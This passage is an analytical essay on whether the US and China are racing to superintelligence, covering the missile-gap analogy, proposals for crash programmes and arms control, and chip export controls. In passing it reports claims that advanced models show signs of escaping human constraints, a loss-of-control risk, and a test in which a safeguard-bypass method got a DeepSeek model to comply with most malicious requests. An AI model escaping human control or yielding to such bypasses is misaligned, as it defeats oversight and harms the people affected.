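The missile gap ended because analysts could count launch pads. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. A government could also fake progress, and its claims would be much harder to disprove than Khrushchev's boasts about missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a convincing pretence could lead other countries to spend heavily on copying something that doesn't exist.

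Belfield proposes monitoring the inputs AI needs instead. Intelligence agencies could watch for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, follow government spending, and track where computing power is and who uses it. This would probably catch a very large secret project. But a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing, so it would be a weaker check than the Corona film was. Even a good count might not be reassuring, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a leader that learns its rival is close has a reason to cut precautions.

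### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Other people want to repeat this history. The clearest example is from 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defence would give their supplies the highest national priority.

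The name "Manhattan Project" suggests urgency and success, but the original depended on secrecy, military control and a world war, which the commission's version would lack. The commission announced its proposal publicly, where Chinese officials could read it. A public crash programme gives a rival a reason to start its own, which a secret one doesn't do, at least until spies find it.

Aschenbrenner makes the more careful case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and argues that China could become competitive once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". His argument therefore doesn't need China to be racing already. He can accept everything Belfield says about 1942 and 1958 and still want to hurry, because he expects China to take AGI seriously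 sooner or later. The historical cases can't refute this, but they do suggest an awkward question for him about whether a highly visible American sprint would prompt China to start racing.

The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* objects to comparing AI competition to the nuclear arms race. It finds similarities between the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan and the race for the bomb, and argues that the Cold War approach of speeding up and denying the other side technology is poorly suited to AI.

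### Ferguson's case for détente

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) also draws on the Cold War but reaches a different conclusion from the commission. He thinks the race with China is real and wants to slow it through arms control.

Spending on AI already far exceeds that of the Manhattan Project. Belfield calculated in 2022 that a sprint on the project's scale would cost about $84 billion a year. Ferguson assumes that four large technology companies will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. That is roughly ten to twenty times as much per year, without any government crash programme.

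Ferguson compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that went unnoticed for 27 years. He argues that China has good reason to fear an American cyberattack and might act first, most likely by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips.

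The comparison is useful but points to a less alarming outcome than Ferguson suggests. Stalin responded to the American nuclear monopoly by building his own bomb, which took four years, rather than by attacking. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to eighteen months, which gives China even more reason to wait and catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that either country would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but says this could change if one side were visibly about to gain a decisive advantage.

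Ferguson wants the two governments to agree on limits on AI and to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading, as the nuclear non-proliferation regime did with the bomb. He admits that the Soviet Union refused to discuss limits until it had caught up, but argues that China needs to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a country that is behind may see limits as a way to keep it behind, and the Soviet precedent supports that reading better than his.

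*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, includes arguments that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI and proposals for new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. One reason to take these ideas seriously is that AI is harder to count than missiles. The first treaty to limit American and Soviet missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites to check that each side was complying, and no comparable tool exists yet for AI.

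## Is the United States in a race with China to superintelligence?

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks many Americans are now making a mistake about China similar to the one American officials made during the missile gap, when they feared hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist. He argues this in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter of Rangeley and Fairfax's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2026). The text was circulating by September 2025, when *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quoted it at length.

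### The fiction and the real competition

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world afterwards "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He doesn't deny that the two countries compete over AI, and his wording allows that the story could become true.

In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, say that rivalry between the United States and China is inevitable for now, in AI as in other fields. But they think the race to AGI is among American companies, which use the spectre of Chinese AGI to justify it.

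The fiction of a race could come true because people with very different beliefs may support the same actions. Some will push their country to reach AGI first because they expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage over all other nations. Others will regard that as fantasy but still want their country to stay ahead in an important "normal" technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh expects the two groups to agree on at least some actions, so people who don't believe in superintelligence may still support policies that bring it closer.

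He also thinks this disagreement about the stakes is itself dangerous. Under the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction, neither side would attack because both would perish. He asks whether that doctrine would have worked if decision makers had vastly different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do.

In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about race narratives, whether or not they were true. The chapter adds a factual claim about China and a claim about who is responsible for the narrative. These claims make the argument easier to test, but much of the chapter would be out of date if Beijing started a crash programme, while the 2018 warning would still apply.

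### Who promoted the story

Ó hÉigeartaigh looked more closely at the story's promoters in *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu, a journalist, presents much of the material in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. She traces the story through advertisements, congressional testimony, lobbying documents, government contracts and the careers of people who moved between technology companies, research institutes and the White House. This method can show who told the story and what they stood to gain, but it is much less useful for showing whether the story changed a decision.

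One of the earliest cases is from 2017, the year Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their paper. According to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch".

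In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047 used the race narrative to campaign against the bill, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to write to their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but the reason he gave was that it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses. The campaign is good evidence of how companies used the race narrative, but not that the narrative caused the veto.

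Military suppliers used the story of a race to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022. In January 2025 Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". That year he also put his name to the "Better dead than Red" warning about the risks of such a contest.

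Commercial interest explains less about the chip controls of October 2022, which cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. Liu traces them partly to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. She also names two research institutes, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Liu discloses that the same foundation, since renamed, is the main funder of her publisher, Transformer, so the finding does not suit her publisher. In the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the China analyst Paul Triolo describes how a general concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to China. Some of the people who helped build the race narrative were therefore trying to prevent a catastrophe.

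People also kept describing a race after the policy it had been used to support was reversed. The Biden administration wanted to win by keeping chips from China. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell more chips abroad. Nvidia, which makes the chips, agrees with Sacks, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter export controls. Each company's view matches its commercial interest, though this doesn't prove that either is insincere.

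### Studies of how people talk about the race

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight by sorting what the speakers said into recurring themes. One theme is "AI nationalism", which links American values to AI development with few restrictions and treats China's approach as one to avoid. Industry witnesses made this link, and several senators then adopted it. This sequence fits Liu's account, although the senators may already have held these views.

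By May 2025, politicians from both parties were speaking of an AI race with China. Abiri quotes a hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, reviewed the academic and policy literature on comparing today's rivalry to the Cold War. They attribute the framing mainly to governments and policy commentators, who treat AI as a matter of national security because it has both civilian and military uses. Their emphasis differs from Liu's. If He and Heeks are right, the narrative would probably have had a large audience in Washington even without Silicon Valley's money, because the military uses of AI are real.

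Chinese debate seems to have no close equivalent of the American story about AGI. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar, told Transformer that Americans tell a heroic story in which one laboratory reaches a frontier and begins a new era for humanity. He doesn't see that "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion. The usual Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses rather than the end of a race.

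### What China is trying to do

China's most detailed plan for AI is the AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and help with an ageing population. According to Liu, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The country's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

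Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, says that Chinese developers are racing to make AI efficient, get people to use it and build it into physical machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts these aims with an American obsession with AGI.

The government's actions are better evidence than its plans, which can mislead. A state that wanted to reach superintelligence first would probably concentrate its scarce chips in a few places, and Liu reports no concerted effort to do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that neither country has shown the secrecy and control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race.

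The evidence about funding is harder to interpret. Liu points out that the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports that the Chinese government has announced a trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI and robotics. Much of that could go to factory robots and have nothing to do with superintelligence. Still, the sum is so large that an American official would not be foolish to see it as proof of a race.

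The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said their companies want to build AGI, though leading Chinese scientists disagree about how to do it. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that making language models ever larger will achieve this and thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim that the race is between American companies is therefore slightly oversimplified. They note that strong Chinese models, which anyone can download, influenced OpenAI's decisions about its own releases. Companies in both countries may be racing even if the Chinese government is not.

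The hardest question is whether China has chosen not to race or simply can't, because the answer affects what kind of rival it is. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power. That explains why China has no crash programme, but it also suggests that China might start one if it had the chips. A 2018 speech cited by Abiri also suggests that China wants to lead. In it, President Xi Jinping ordered the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies".

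Chinese views are also changing. In a 2025 article, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers were not convinced that AGI was close. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said the essay's language on existential risk was the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

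The essay supports both sides of the argument. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Party would "wake up to AGI", and the essay looks like a sign that this is happening. But it also presents very powerful AI as a danger, and a government that fears losing control has a reason to want limits. The evidence as a whole supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that Beijing has no crash programme for superintelligence, but it gives much less support to the assumption that this will last.

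### The case for staying ahead

Many supporters of an American lead would want one even if China weren't racing. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente", an idea he took from a RAND draft. A group of democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. The group would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits for becoming democracies, and confront those that refused with superior military power.

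Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, makes a more detailed case for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people sometimes refuse. Powerful AI could remove that limit. It could also change the military balance quickly, because a government could put a new capability into use within weeks. Anthropic gives the example that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used the software flaws it found to attack American infrastructure before anyone had repaired them.

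None of this depends on what China states about AGI in its plans. A government that acquires such a model to improve its factories can still use it to hack into power stations. This is the best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh, because someone can accept most of his evidence and still conclude that a lead matters. Anthropic even agrees that the word "race" is misleading, since it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

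Anthropic also argues that an American lead would make AI safer. If Chinese laboratories caught up with American ones, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In American government tests using a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

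The weakness of this argument is that American companies also compete with each other. Even if American laboratories were two years ahead of DeepSeek, Anthropic would still have OpenAI and Google close behind it and would still be under pressure to release early. Only an agreement among the American companies, or a law that bound them all, could turn a national lead into time for safety work, and the race narrative makes such a law harder to pass. Anthropic would also gain commercially from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors, though its figures deserve an answer whatever its motives.

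### How much a lead is worth

A lead of a year or two could matter a great deal if AI speeds up research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a country six months behind would lack five years of progress at today's pace, and a country two years behind would lack twenty. The leader might then be able to find every enemy submarine or shoot down every missile. People who call the contest winner-takes-all usually mean something like this, and Liu reports that similar ideas became popular in Washington during the Biden administration.

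This reasoning fails if the follower can copy the leader. Lawfare published an argument that AI knowledge leaks, so racing ahead also speeds up competitors. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) calls the American edge "largely meaningless" for the same reason. China's record with other technologies is a reason to be sceptical of decisive strategic advantage, according to an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

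Anthropic answers that copying still takes computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Better methods can make up for some of the difference. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained two of its best-known models on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier American restrictions. Anthropic replies that finding better methods takes many experiments, which also need chips. China can stay close enough to make a decisive American victory unlikely and still be far enough behind for the gap to matter in a war.

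### The risks of trying to win

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, weighs three dangers against the benefits of a lead. The United States might lose the race, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of AI. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the worst danger because it would harm the winner as much as the loser.

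In their account, war could start even if nobody builds superintelligence. Governments under pressure might hand more military decisions to AI, leaving less time to think in a crisis. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, both sides could believe they would win. A government might also attack early because it feared, rightly or wrongly, that its nuclear deterrent was about to stop working. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar escalation over chips, in which tougher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. A plan to secure a two-year lead has to avoid provoking such a conflict during those two years.

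Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to the problem of aligning AI, even with a rival. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so sharing makes sense even without trust. But a technique that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Governments would therefore have to choose carefully what to share.

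### Talks and chip controls in 2026

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see strong interest within China in cooperating on AI risks. Chinese specialists launched a national counterpart to the West's AI safety institutes in February 2025, and Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan for global AI governance that July. Anthropic supports safety talks too, but thinks they work best when the United States is far ahead.

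Just before a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, the White House published an AI plan that begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A participant at the meeting told Samm Sacks, an American researcher, that this made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it describes the effect that Ó hÉigeartaigh fears.

By spring 2026 the two governments were considering official talks on AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Liu cites. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the effort, although he had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

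The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls on chips. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. But on 19 November 2026 a new American rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are. According to *The Business Times*, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects to wait a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses access to this computing power entirely. That loss would lengthen the American lead, but it would also give Beijing a stronger reason to treat AI as a race.
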